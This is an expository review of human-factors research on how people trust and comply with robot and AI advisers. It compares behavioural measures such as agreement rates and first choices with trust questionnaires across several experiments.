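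This distinction affects what a designer should tell Hana. She needs to know when the robot is likely to be wrong. Telling her that it is right 70% of the time might change how often she follows it, but how often she followed it was not the problem.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way, including Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews. The machine was so much better at the task than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance in every condition. Their own judgement added hardly anything to its predictions. A higher agreement rate was therefore nearly always an improvement, so researchers could learn little from the task about whether people know when to disagree.

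In another experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, as Hana did. An agreement rate or a switch fraction would have shown the smaller of the two problems.

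With only ten buildings, the method's benchmark will be too high, because ten are far too few to establish that the robot is right three times out of four whenever Goran says 45. Larger experiments have the same problem if every case is different, as hotel reviews are. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions still held. The method also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it doesn't yet cover someone like Fiona, who settles on a number in between.

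Campagner and colleagues raise a different objection, that this approach rewards people for accepting right advice but not for rejecting wrong advice. That is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, since Goran and Hana have the same level. It seems less fair to the framework as a whole, because Hana's discrimination loss comes partly from accepting wrong advice about buildings 9 and 10.

### Seeing the advice at once or answering first

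Most of these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice, and this may change what they do next. In a one-step workflow, people see the advice together with the question. In a two-step workflow, they answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps. The reconnaissance missions used a one-step workflow, so researchers can calculate compliance from them but not a switch fraction.

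The two-step workflow may be a safeguard as well as a way to measure trust, because people who have committed to an answer have already thought about the question and might be harder to mislead. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance, compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once. In a study of veterinary radiologists, those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

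Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis, of a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, gave a more mixed result. Fogliato's team had asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between the two workflows. Compared with the ideal decision-maker, people who answered first came closer to following the AI the right number of times, but were slightly worse at picking the right cases in which to follow it.

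Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the workflows directly and measured trust through both behaviour and self-report. They asked people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant read the records of 15 students, including their grades, family background and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave its own prediction, which was wrong for four of the 15. Half the participants saw this prediction at once, and half saw it only after giving a first answer of their own. In each half, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before they learned whether any of their answers were right. The analysis included 298 participants.

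The two-step workflow increased overreliance. It raised the estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. It may also have raised agreement overall, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put some work into a case were more open to a second opinion. Some participants may also have reached the AI's wrong answer on their own and then taken its prediction as confirmation. The overreliance measure cannot separate these explanations, because it counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. Everyone also saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend partly on which students those predictions were about. It is good evidence that answering first doesn't reliably prevent overreliance, but weaker evidence that it generally increases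 it.

By contrast, the workflow had no overall effect on reported trust. Its effect depended on whether the AI gave explanations. Among people who saw explanations, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with two steps and 3.09 with one. Among those who didn't, it was 3.20 with two steps and 3.25 with one. A researcher who tested only the two-step workflow would therefore conclude that explanations raise trust, while one who tested only the one-step workflow would conclude that they lower it.

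Reported trust was only loosely related to behaviour. It correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch fraction, so it shared about 6% of its variation with each. The two behavioural measures correlated with each other at 0.70. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed its advice about as often as everyone else.

The agreement rate averaged 73%, but among participants who answered first, about 58% of answers would have matched the AI's anyway if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. These participants were right 67% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. When the AI contradicted them, they switched in only 35% of cases. Spillner and colleagues recommend using two steps to study how people's intuitions differ from an AI's, and then testing the finished system in the workflow its users will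 have.

### Confidence, feedback and money

The choice of questions can also greatly affect a switch fraction. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the fifth discussion was always about a question the student had felt unsure about. A model that had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier discussions persuaded the student 89% of the time. In a later experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and a model with the same record succeeded 48% of the time.

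Most of the drop from 89% to 48% may come from the choice of question rather than a fall in trust. The students' average confidence was 23% in the first case and 95% in the second. By the researchers' formula, chance switching would account for about 39 and 3 percentage points, which leaves roughly 50 and 45 for the model's influence. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that people's confidence ratings are accurate.

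Neither group had learned whether the model's earlier answers were right. In the later experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some students to receive the correct answer after each discussion. These students went along with the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a researcher who wants to know whether compliance reflects an AI's reliability has to check what participants could learn about that reliability. Participants in the reconnaissance missions received this kind of feedback, but Spillner's did not.

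Small payments can also change behaviour. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked each person six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to get the right answer.

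In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without the AI, compared with 6% and 3% when they could consult it. Most behavioural measures would miss this effect because most tasks force people to choose an answer.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. These were the results among people who had access to the AI:

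| Experiment | Requests for advice, out of six: unpaid → paid | Right answers: unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, payment explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% |
| Study 3, reminder with every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | no requests needed | 7% → 14% |

People asked for less advice when money depended on their accuracy, and they were right more often. Everyone in Study 4 saw the advice, so asking for less of it cannot explain the improvement there. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people who stood to gain or lose money were more willing to override the AI.

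The researchers did not count how often people's answers matched the AI's, so this is an inference from the number of right answers. A rough calculation supports it. In these three experiments, the advice came from a fixed set of 18 stored answers, three for each question. Two of these, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, could have passed as correct under the marking scheme, so someone who copied every answer would score about 11% on average. The unpaid participants scored between 7% and 11%, close to that figure, and the paid participants scored higher.

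Overriding the AI seems a likelier explanation than paid participants looking up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. In Studies 3 and 4, payment made no difference to the scores of people without AI advice, who had the same reason to look things up. However, a dubious answer from the AI could also have prompted some people to check.

The payments had a limited effect. Paid participants still asked for advice on at least three-quarters of the questions, and they remained less accurate than people without AI, who got between 27% and 33% of answers right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) likewise found that payment combined with feedback improved people's performance, but that wrong answers from an AI still made them less accurate.

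In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the paid and unpaid groups used the same AI and got the same answers from it. A researcher who had only the logs might conclude that the paid group trusted the AI less, when its members may just have had more reason to think carefully.

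## Does early behaviour predict later compliance better than a questionnaire?

An AI system that could predict who was likely to ignore its advice could give those people a fuller explanation from the start. The prediction could come from a questionnaire about trust, or from how people respond to the first few recommendations. Gurney and colleagues compared these two approaches in 2023, using data from three reconnaissance experiments. Early behaviour predicted later compliance better than the questionnaire in most of their comparisons. But it improved the predictions only slightly, and the questionnaire was about trusting other people rather than robots.

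The same researchers published a similar comparison in 2022, in which a behavioural measure predicted both compliance and success in a reconnaissance mission better than a common trust inventory did. Gurney and colleagues list the earlier work among the sources of their data on the 45-building mission, so it isn't independent support for the 2023 findings. The result for success also adds little, because the robot was usually right, so people who followed it more often tended to do better.

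### Three experiments and five predictors

Participants in all three experiments filled in the Disposition to Trust Inventory (DTI) before they met a robot.

The analysis of the 24-building experiment from 2016 covers 198 online workers, each of whom worked with the same version of the robot in all three missions. Four of the eight versions were never wrong, and the other four were wrong 20% of the time. Nobody told participants whether they had the same robot in each mission, and the robot began each mission as if it had never worked with them before.

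The cadet experiment had 53 participants, and the main analysis includes 49 of them. Participants searched 120 buildings over eight missions, with a different robot in each mission. Some robots acknowledged their mistakes, some stated how confident they were, and some looked like dogs. Everyone searched the buildings in the same order, but the order of the robots was random.

The 45-building experiment had 148 online workers and one long mission. Its three versions of the robot differed only in their explanations. All three made the same five mistakes at the same points, starting at building six. Two of these mistakes could kill a participant who followed the advice during the mission.

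Gurney and colleagues tested five predictors:

- The DTI score is the average of a person's 12 answers.
- First choice is whether the person followed the robot's recommendation at the first building.
- First-mission compliance is the share of recommendations the person followed in the first mission. It applies only to the two experiments with several missions.
- The choice after the first mistake is whether the person followed the robot at building seven of the 45-building mission, just after its first error.
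- Average compliance up to that choice is the share of recommendations the person followed in buildings one to seven.

The outcome was always the share of recommendations the person followed in the remaining buildings, so no decision counted as both predictor and outcome. In the 24-building experiment, for example, the first choice was used to predict compliance in buildings 2 to 24.

### Testing whether a predictor adds anything

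The researchers used regression, as they had for the trust ratings. They first predicted each person's later compliance from the version of the robot alone, which for the cadets was the version in their first mission. They then added the DTI score, the early behaviour, or both, and checked how much the predictions improved.

R-squared (R²) measures how accurate the equation's forecasts are. Forecasting the group's average compliance for every participant gives a baseline sum of squared errors, and R² is the proportion by which the equation reduces that sum. It is 0 if the equation does no better than the average and 1 if every forecast is exactly right.

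Adding a predictor never lowers R², even if the predictor is useless, because chance patterns in the data nearly always improve the fit a little. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce. It applies to nested equations, meaning that the larger equation contains everything in the smaller one plus something new. With one new predictor, the formula is:

F = (R² of larger equation − R² of smaller equation) ÷ ((1 − R² of larger equation) ÷ *d*)

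Here *d* is the number of participants minus the number of coefficients in the larger equation. A useless predictor gives an F of about 1 on average.

In the 24-building experiment, the robot's version alone gave an R² of 0.420, and adding first choice raised it to 0.452. The larger equation has nine coefficients: a constant, seven for the differences between the eight versions of the robot, and one for first choice. So *d* is 198 − 9 = 189, and:

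F = (0.452 − 0.420) ÷ ((1 − 0.452) ÷ 189) = 11.0

If first choice had no real connection with later compliance, an F this large would turn up in about one experiment in a thousand.

Adding the DTI questionnaire instead raised R² only to 0.422. The published F is 0.83, and a predictor unrelated to the outcome would produce an F at least that large 36% of the time. Adding a column of random numbers would have raised R² by about 0.003 on average, so the questionnaire did not detectably improve the prediction.

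The equation with both predictors had an R² of 0.453. Adding first choice to the DTI clearly improved the prediction, while the DTI contributed almost nothing beyond first choice.

### What predicted later compliance

The table gives R² for every comparison Gurney and colleagues reported. Each row has its own outcome, so the figures can be compared across a row but not always down a column.

| Early behaviour → outcome | Robot's version only | With DTI | With early behaviour | With both |
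|---|---|---|---|---|
| **24-building experiment** | | | | |
| First choice → buildings 2–24 | 0.420 | 0.422 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| First-mission compliance → buildings 9–24 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| **Cadet experiment** | | | | |
| First choice → buildings 2–120 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| First-mission compliance → buildings 16–120 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| **45-building experiment** | | | | |
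| First choice → buildings 2–45 | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| Choice after first mistake → buildings 8–45 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.220 | 0.263 |
| Average compliance up to that choice → buildings 8–45 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.223 | 0.269 |

In the 24-building experiment, people who followed the first recommendation later complied 8.6 percentage points more often than those who didn't, a difference of about two of the remaining 23 buildings. First-mission compliance predicted later compliance better, as expected, since it uses eight decisions to predict 16 rather than one to predict 23. The DTI predicted neither outcome. But the version of the robot mattered far more than anything the researchers knew about the person, presumably because half the participants had a robot that never made a mistake.

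The cadets' results are harder to make sense of. First choice again predicted later compliance, with a difference of 4.3 percentage points, or about five buildings out of 119. First-mission compliance, which includes that first choice and 14 more, did not predict it, and its coefficient was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. If early behaviour reflects something lasting about a person, 15 decisions should predict later compliance better than one decision does.

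Gurney and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is the design, the small sample or a weakness in the measure. Part of the cause may be that first choice was tested against compliance in the other 14 buildings of the first mission as well as the later missions, while first-mission compliance was tested only against behaviour with seven new robots. Some of first choice's success may therefore come from decisions about the same robot. With 49 people, its success could also be partly luck. The researchers conclude only that behaviour was a better predictor than the DTI in this experiment, and say they can't be conclusive about whether it predicted later compliance.

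In the 45-building experiment, all three behavioural measures predicted later compliance. People who followed the first recommendation later complied 11.5 percentage points more often than those who didn't, and people who followed the robot at building seven, just after its first mistake, later complied 18.7 points more often. Average compliance over the first seven buildings was about as good a predictor as the choice at building seven alone.

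But the DTI also predicted compliance in this experiment, though in the wrong direction. People who said they trusted others more followed the robot less, and each extra point on the questionnaire went with 5.2 percentage points less compliance, or about two buildings out of 44. The effect was statistically significant and remained so when any of the behavioural measures was added to the equation, so the DTI picked up something that people's early decisions did not fully reflect.

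A measure that reliably accounts for differences in behaviour is useful to a designer whether the relationship is positive or negative, as Gurney and colleagues point out. But the relationship was close to zero in two experiments and negative in the third, so a designer starting a fourth would not know which to expect. It is also unclear whether the trusting participants were worse off for complying less, because the published analysis doesn't separate right advice from wrong. The robot was wrong five times, and if they mostly rejected its wrong advice, their lower compliance was an improvement.

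The DTI's developers expected disposition to matter most at the start, so DTI scores might predict people's initial behaviour and lose their value only as people learn about the robot. The researchers tested this and found no significant relationship between DTI scores and first choice in any experiment. The result was the same when they used the first five choices.

They call this strong evidence that the DTI is unrelated to early compliance, but that overstates the result, at least for the cadets. The cadets' data are compatible with an extra DTI point lowering the chance of following the first recommendation by as much as 18 percentage points or raising it by as much as 19. The 24-building experiment is more informative because its range is narrower, from about 2 points lower to 6 or 7 points higher, which is compatible with a small effect but not a large one.

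### How much better, and better for whom?

First choice was a positive and statistically significant predictor of later compliance in three separate groups of people, which is better evidence than one large effect in one group. But it improved forecasts only slightly. In the 45-building experiment, forecasts based on the robot's version alone were typically off by about 19.3 percentage points, or 8.5 buildings out of 44. Adding first choice reduced the typical error to 18.5 points, or 8.1 buildings. A system that tailored its explanations to each person's first choice would therefore often give people the wrong ones.

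Even these figures are probably a little optimistic, because Gurney and colleagues calculated them from the same people they had used to fit the equations. They did not run the usual test, which is to fit an equation to some of the participants and use it to forecast the compliance of the rest. Correcting R² for the number of predictors gives a value below zero for the cadets' first-mission compliance, so that equation would probably have done worse on new cadets than forecasting the average for everyone.

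The evidence that behaviour predicts better than the questionnaire is also indirect. An F-test can show that each predictor improves on the robot's version alone, but it can't compare the DTI equation with the first-choice equation, because neither contains the other. This matters little for the 24-building experiment, where only first choice improved the prediction. In the 45-building experiment both did, with R² values of 0.125 for first choice and 0.096 for the DTI. The researchers don't report testing whether that difference is statistically significant.

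Some of the behavioural measures had an advantage because they were taken later than the questionnaire. People filled in the DTI before they had seen the robot do anything. By building seven of the 45-building mission, they had seen it succeed several times and fail once, so whether they followed it then reflects what they had learned about this robot as well as any general readiness to trust. The same is true of first-mission compliance. Of the four behavioural measures, only first choice came before any feedback, although participants had already read the robot's first message.

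However, early behaviour can't help a designer adapt the robot's first message, because the person hasn't made a choice yet. Gurney and colleagues accept that it is also no use when a person gets advice only once. A good questionnaire would be valuable in that situation, but the DTI does not appear to be one.

### A question about people in general

Psychologists found much the same problem decades before anyone used questionnaires to measure trust in robots. In 1937, Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes barely correlated with how much they cheated. In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of such studies and concluded that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero.

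Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that many of these studies had compared things that did not match. They described both attitudes and behaviours by four elements: the target, the action, the context and the time. Attitudes predicted behaviour well, they found, only when at least the target and the action were the same for both. This is now known as the principle of compatibility. The DTI fails it badly:

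| | Target | Action | Context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI | People in general | Trusting them | Any | Usually |
| First choice | This robot | Following its advice | This mission | The first building |
| Later compliance | This robot | Following its advice | This mission | The remaining buildings |

The effect of a mismatch can be large. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus of eight studies that varied only compatibility. Attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54 (29% of the variation in behaviour), while general attitudes correlated with it at 0.13 (less than 2%). By that standard, the DTI's failure in the 24-building and cadet experiments is about what one should expect. The negative relationship in the 45-building experiment is still a puzzle, because a mismatch should weaken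 a correlation but not reverse it.

General attitudes do predict behaviour when many different behaviours are added together. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. General attitudes to religion predicted most of the individual behaviours poorly but correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total, because the total covered many different ways of being religious. Compliance over dozens of buildings is also a total, but following the same robot's advice 44 times repeats one action, which makes the measure more reliable but no broader. A comparable test of the DTI would have to count how often people lend things to neighbours, believe what colleagues tell them, or take a stranger's directions.

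A fairer contest would therefore use a questionnaire about the robot. People could say, for instance, how many of its next 20 recommendations they expect to follow. Two older findings reviewed by Ajzen and colleagues suggest that the details of such a questionnaire would matter:

- Kerry Courneya and Edward McAuley asked people about their plans to exercise over the next four weeks. Plans stated as a number of sessions correlated with later exercise at 0.60, and plans stated as a likelihood at 0.44. Past exercise correlated with later exercise at 0.62. This figure fell only to 0.55 after the researchers allowed for the likelihood answers, but to 0.34 after they allowed for the numbers. Much of the apparent advantage of past behaviour came from asking about intentions in different units.
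- Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio measured how interesting people found five kinds of puzzle. Among people who had tried the puzzles, interest correlated at just over 0.5 with what they chose to do later. Among those who had only seen a description and some solved examples, it correlated at about 0.2. A questionnaire about a robot might likewise predict better after a few buildings than before the first.

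Some of the data for such a comparison already exist. Participants in the 24-building experiment rated their trust after the first mission, and Gurney and colleagues analysed those ratings for another purpose. The ratings could have been tested against first-mission compliance as predictors of behaviour in the other two missions, although many of the ability ratings are incomplete. The paper comparing predictors used the DTI as its only self-report measure, so it can't support the broader claim in its abstract that differences in initial behaviour are, in general, better predictors than differences in self-reported trust attitudes.

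Early behaviour might still improve predictions from a questionnaire that asks about the same behaviour it is meant to predict. In a study of student exercise that Ajzen and colleagues also describe, answers to questions about attitudes, intentions and related beliefs accounted for 41% of the variation in exercise six months later. Adding past exercise raised this to 54%.

A recent experiment with AI agents had a similar result. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had people play a six-round game with each of five agents, and let them talk to the agent before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted each choice. When players had said what they would do, adding the conversation to the record of earlier choices barely changed the models' accuracy. The conversation improved predictions when players kept their word and made them worse when players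 broke it. The players' statements were about the same choice the models were predicting. But players in a game like this may have a reason to mislead the agent, which people answering a researcher's questions about a robot usually don't.

### Why past behaviour predicts

Gurney and colleagues accept the maxim that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour, provided that the forecast does not reach far ahead, the decisions are similar, and the person is stable. A single reconnaissance mission meets these conditions very well, since each decision comes soon after the last and is nearly the same.

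Past behaviour is not always the best predictor of later behaviour. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined the results of 64 studies that had measured past behaviour and attitudes. Overall, later behaviour correlated at 0.54 with intentions, 0.39 with past behaviour and 0.33 with attitudes to the behaviour. Past behaviour therefore predicted later behaviour slightly better than attitudes did but clearly less well than intentions, at least when all the measures referred to the same thing.

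The correlation between past and later behaviour was 0.59 for things people do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, but only 0.27 for things they do once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as giving blood. Intentions predicted about equally well in both cases. The cadets may resemble the blood donors, since they dealt with a new robot in every mission. That would help explain why their first-mission compliance predicted nothing.

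Ouellette and Wood attribute much of the effect of past behaviour on later behaviour in stable settings to habit. People repeat a well-practised action when the usual cues appear, without deciding again each time. Habit might explain why a participant at the fortieth building of a long mission clicks the same button as before, but it can't explain why the first choice predicts later ones, because nobody forms a habit from a single decision.

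It seems more likely that the same beliefs and preferences lie behind the first decision and the later ones, in which case past behaviour would predict later behaviour because it stands in for these causes. The psychologist Icek Ajzen has long made this objection to treating past behaviour as an explanation. As Ouellette and Wood report his argument, saying that someone arrives on time because they tend to be punctual explains little. They reply that past behaviour often remains a significant predictor after researchers allow for people's attitudes and intentions. It did in 11 of the 13 studies they could check for intentions, and in all four that also measured attitudes and the views of other people. But they acknowledge that another, unmeasured factor could still be responsible.

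The first choice may also affect later compliance. A participant who follows a correct "safe" saves a minute and finds that the robot was right. Someone who wears the gear anyway also learns that the building was safe, but may credit their own caution for the good result. If early successes build trust, as Lee and See hypothesise, two people with the same disposition could come to differ in compliance because one of them happened to follow the robot's advice at the first building. First choice would then correlate with later compliance, just as it would if the choice had revealed a lasting difference between them.

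### Predicting compliance and measuring trust

A measure can predict compliance well without measuring trust well. Suppose Irene trusts the robot but wears the gear in every building because she would hate to start again. Jonas doesn't trust the robot, but he never wears the gear because he finds it tedious. When the robot says the first building is safe, Jonas leaves his gear off, which counts as compliance, and Irene puts hers on, which doesn't. If the robot also calls most of the later buildings safe, Jonas will keep complying more often than Irene. Their first choices correctly predict their later compliance, but would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that Jonas trusts the robot more.

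Gurney and colleagues consider whether trust is only a small part of compliance, and early behaviour predicts well because it captures other, unidentified factors. They reject this because trust questionnaires such as the DTI account for so little of the variation in compliance. But the DTI measures trust in people in general, so its poor predictions don't show what early behaviour measures. Early behaviour could reflect trust in the robot, dislike of the gear, fear of dying in the simulation or careless clicking, and the DTI would predict compliance poorly in each case.

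They also suggest that early behaviour reflects a person's true predisposition to trust more accurately than the DTI does. As they say, this assumes that trust and compliance are related in the way other researchers have supposed. Yet they later question that assumption to explain why the DTI failed. They cite the Covid-19 pandemic, when trusting people in Europe complied more with government policies, while compliance in Singapore was poor despite general trust in the government. If the link between trust and compliance is that uncertain, success in predicting compliance is weak evidence that a measure captures trust.

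In the cadet experiment, cadets who complied more with their first robot did not detectably comply more with the next seven. They should have if early compliance measures a general readiness to trust. The result therefore does not support that idea, although with 49 cadets the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

More recent papers tend to distinguish trust from reliance. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measures whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict and how much they say they trust it, and treats these as different layers of the sequence from beliefs to behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that reviews of the field warn against treating people's reliance on a system as a sign that it deserves their trust. Raees and Papangelis also recommend measuring reliance separately from trust, partly because people may highly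 trust a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice.

Gurney and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that their test of the DTI was unfair, because other researchers had already used it the same way. Studies with robots had found it predictive in some cases and not in others. They argue that the DTI can predict compliance only if disposition to trust is a stable trait, the DTI measures it accurately, and the disposition applies to robots as well as people and increases compliance. Their data can't show which of these conditions failed. The principle of compatibility makes the step from people to robots a likely cause, but that explanation doesn't make the DTI any more useful to someone building a robot.

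Their practical advice is to test a borrowed questionnaire against the behaviour it is supposed to predict, and to compare it with simple measures the system already records, such as a person's first choice. A designer can use that choice to forecast compliance without knowing whether it reflects trust, but will find it harder to decide what to do about a low forecast. More evidence of the robot's accuracy might persuade someone who doubts it, but would have little effect on Irene, who already thinks the robot is excellent.

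## How closely reported trust and behaviour agree in other studies

The DTI asks about people in general, so its failure with the reconnaissance robots does not show how well questions about the system itself would predict behaviour. Researchers have compared such questions with behaviour in several other settings, with mixed results. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite Yu and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between reported trust and behaviour, and Wiegmann and colleagues, who found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability diverged from how they used it. Schmitt and colleagues had people answer comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and found a large enough gap between what participants reported and what they did to name it the "trust reliance paradox".

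### Ratings of a robot after each mission

Of the studies below, the 2016 reconnaissance experiment had the closest agreement between reported trust and behaviour. Wang and colleagues averaged each participant's post-mission ratings of the robot's ability and compared the average with that participant's compliance over all three missions. The correlation was 0.43, so the two measures shared about 19% of their variation.

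Much of this agreement came from differences between the robots. People whose robot was always right rated its ability at 6.4 out of 7 on average and followed 92% of its recommendations. Those whose robot had the faulty camera rated its ability at 5.4 and followed 80%. Even if trust did not affect behaviour, the combined data would show a correlation because one group scored higher on both measures.

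The robots also differed in what they explained, which made six versions. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that differences between the groups given each version produced well over half of the 0.43 correlation. Among people who had the same version, the correlation was only about 0.2, which means one measure explained about 4% of the variation in the other.

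Average trust ratings can give a designer some idea of which of several robots people will follow most. Individual ratings are less useful for predicting which users of one robot are likely to ignore it, because reported trust and compliance agreed only weakly among people who shared a robot. The larger figure may partly reflect an effect of trust, if a better robot earns more trust and that trust raises compliance. But participants also found out at each building whether the robot had been right, and they could have acted on that record whatever their attitude to the robot.

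The 0.43 shows how closely reported trust and compliance agreed over the same period, when each could have influenced the other. It doesn't show how well reported trust predicts later compliance, because participants had made a third of the decisions that counted towards their compliance before they first rated the robot.

The trust ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.71, with how well people said in the same surveys that they understood the robot's decisions. Part of that correlation may come from people's habits in filling in questionnaires, which don't affect a log of their decisions.

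### Seventeen aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 US Army aviators questions about automation both before and during a simulator task. In each of four trials, lasting about five minutes, the aviators monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks, either whenever they liked or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

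Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their disposition to trust automation. After each trial, they rated the automation they had just used on the Jian checklist. Aviators with a more trusting disposition gave higher ratings, but the relationship was barely significant (p = 0.047). Neither questionnaire significantly predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they complied with a prompt.

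Workload did predict compliance. The aviators reported their workload several times during each trial, and it averaged 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Unprompted use also varied by task. Across the 68 trials, aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

A sample of 17 people is too small to establish Ranes and colleagues' conclusion that self-reported trust was unrelated to actual use. Even if the correlation in a sample of that size were exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.48 and 0.48, which includes the 0.43 from the robot experiment. If the true correlation were 0.43, a study of 17 people would find a statistically significant result only about two times in five. A study would need about 40 people to find one four times in five.

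The checklist had a somewhat better chance than the disposition questionnaire of showing a link with behaviour, because the aviators filled it in four times. The researchers could therefore compare each person's trials as well as different people. The disposition questionnaire gave only 17 scores.

The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, with no detectable difference. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to people with four tasks to manage. That is plausible, but if people hand over a task because they are busy, even a perfect measure of their trust would predict little about how long they use the automation. Time spent using it is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a trust questionnaire.

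### A face-recognition system that was always right

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed 56 people in London 160 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. Participants first answered alone, then saw a face recognition system's verdict and answered again. They knew that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. It made no mistakes in this study, but no participant always followed it, so none got every pair right.

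The researchers measured how much people followed the system by how far it closed the gap between their own accuracy and a perfect score:

adherence = (accuracy with the system − accuracy alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone)

Someone who was right 70% of the time alone and 85% with the system would have an adherence score of 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. The system was always right, so people disagreed with it exactly when their own first answer was wrong. Adherence is therefore close to the switch fraction, but it is lower if people abandon right answers.

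After the last pair, participants answered ten questions about their trust in AI, adapted from research on citizens' views of police use of AI. The answers were consistent across questions (Cronbach's alpha was 0.84), but the total score had almost no correlation with adherence (−0.04). It also had no significant correlation with any other measure the researchers compared it with, including how accurate participants thought the system was.

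That last estimate, from a single question about the system itself, correlated at 0.22 with adherence, which was not statistically significant. It correlated at 0.38 with people's accuracy when using the system, but also at 0.33 with their accuracy without it. Perhaps attentive participants were better at matching faces and also remembered what the researchers had told them about the system. In that case, the estimate would correlate with accuracy without causing anyone to follow the advice.

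The table compares these results with the correlation in Spillner and colleagues' student-support experiment. The last column is a calculation of how much chance could have affected each figure.

| Study | Reported trust | Behaviour | People | Correlation | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Robot's ability | Compliance | 139 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.56 |
| Spillner and colleagues | The AI adviser | Agreement rate | 298 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
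| Mueller and colleagues | AI in general | Adherence | 56 | −0.04 | −0.30 to 0.23 |

The face-matching result is therefore hard to reconcile with a correlation as high as 0.43, but it doesn't exclude one of 0.2. It also doesn't settle the question for face matching. Two members of the team, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock, co-wrote a 2024 paper whose title states that trust in automation influences accuracy on such tasks.

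Averaging the three correlations would not show the usual strength of the relationship, because the result would depend mostly on which studies were included. The studies' questions were about different things, and one study varied the adviser's quality while another used a perfect adviser.

### Advice that people doubted but accepted

The clinician pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recorded a trust rating and a decision for every recommendation. Each of the 68 participants saw 21 fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, after allowing for other factors, but still accepted 374 of the 748 (50%).

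The researchers see this as a possible gap between trust and reliance. But the two measures moved in the same direction, since participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations. (These percentages count 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Without those decisions, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and 87% of the right ones.) People can rate advice near the middle of the scale and still accept it, so accepting half of the recommendations with such ratings isn't necessarily inconsistent.

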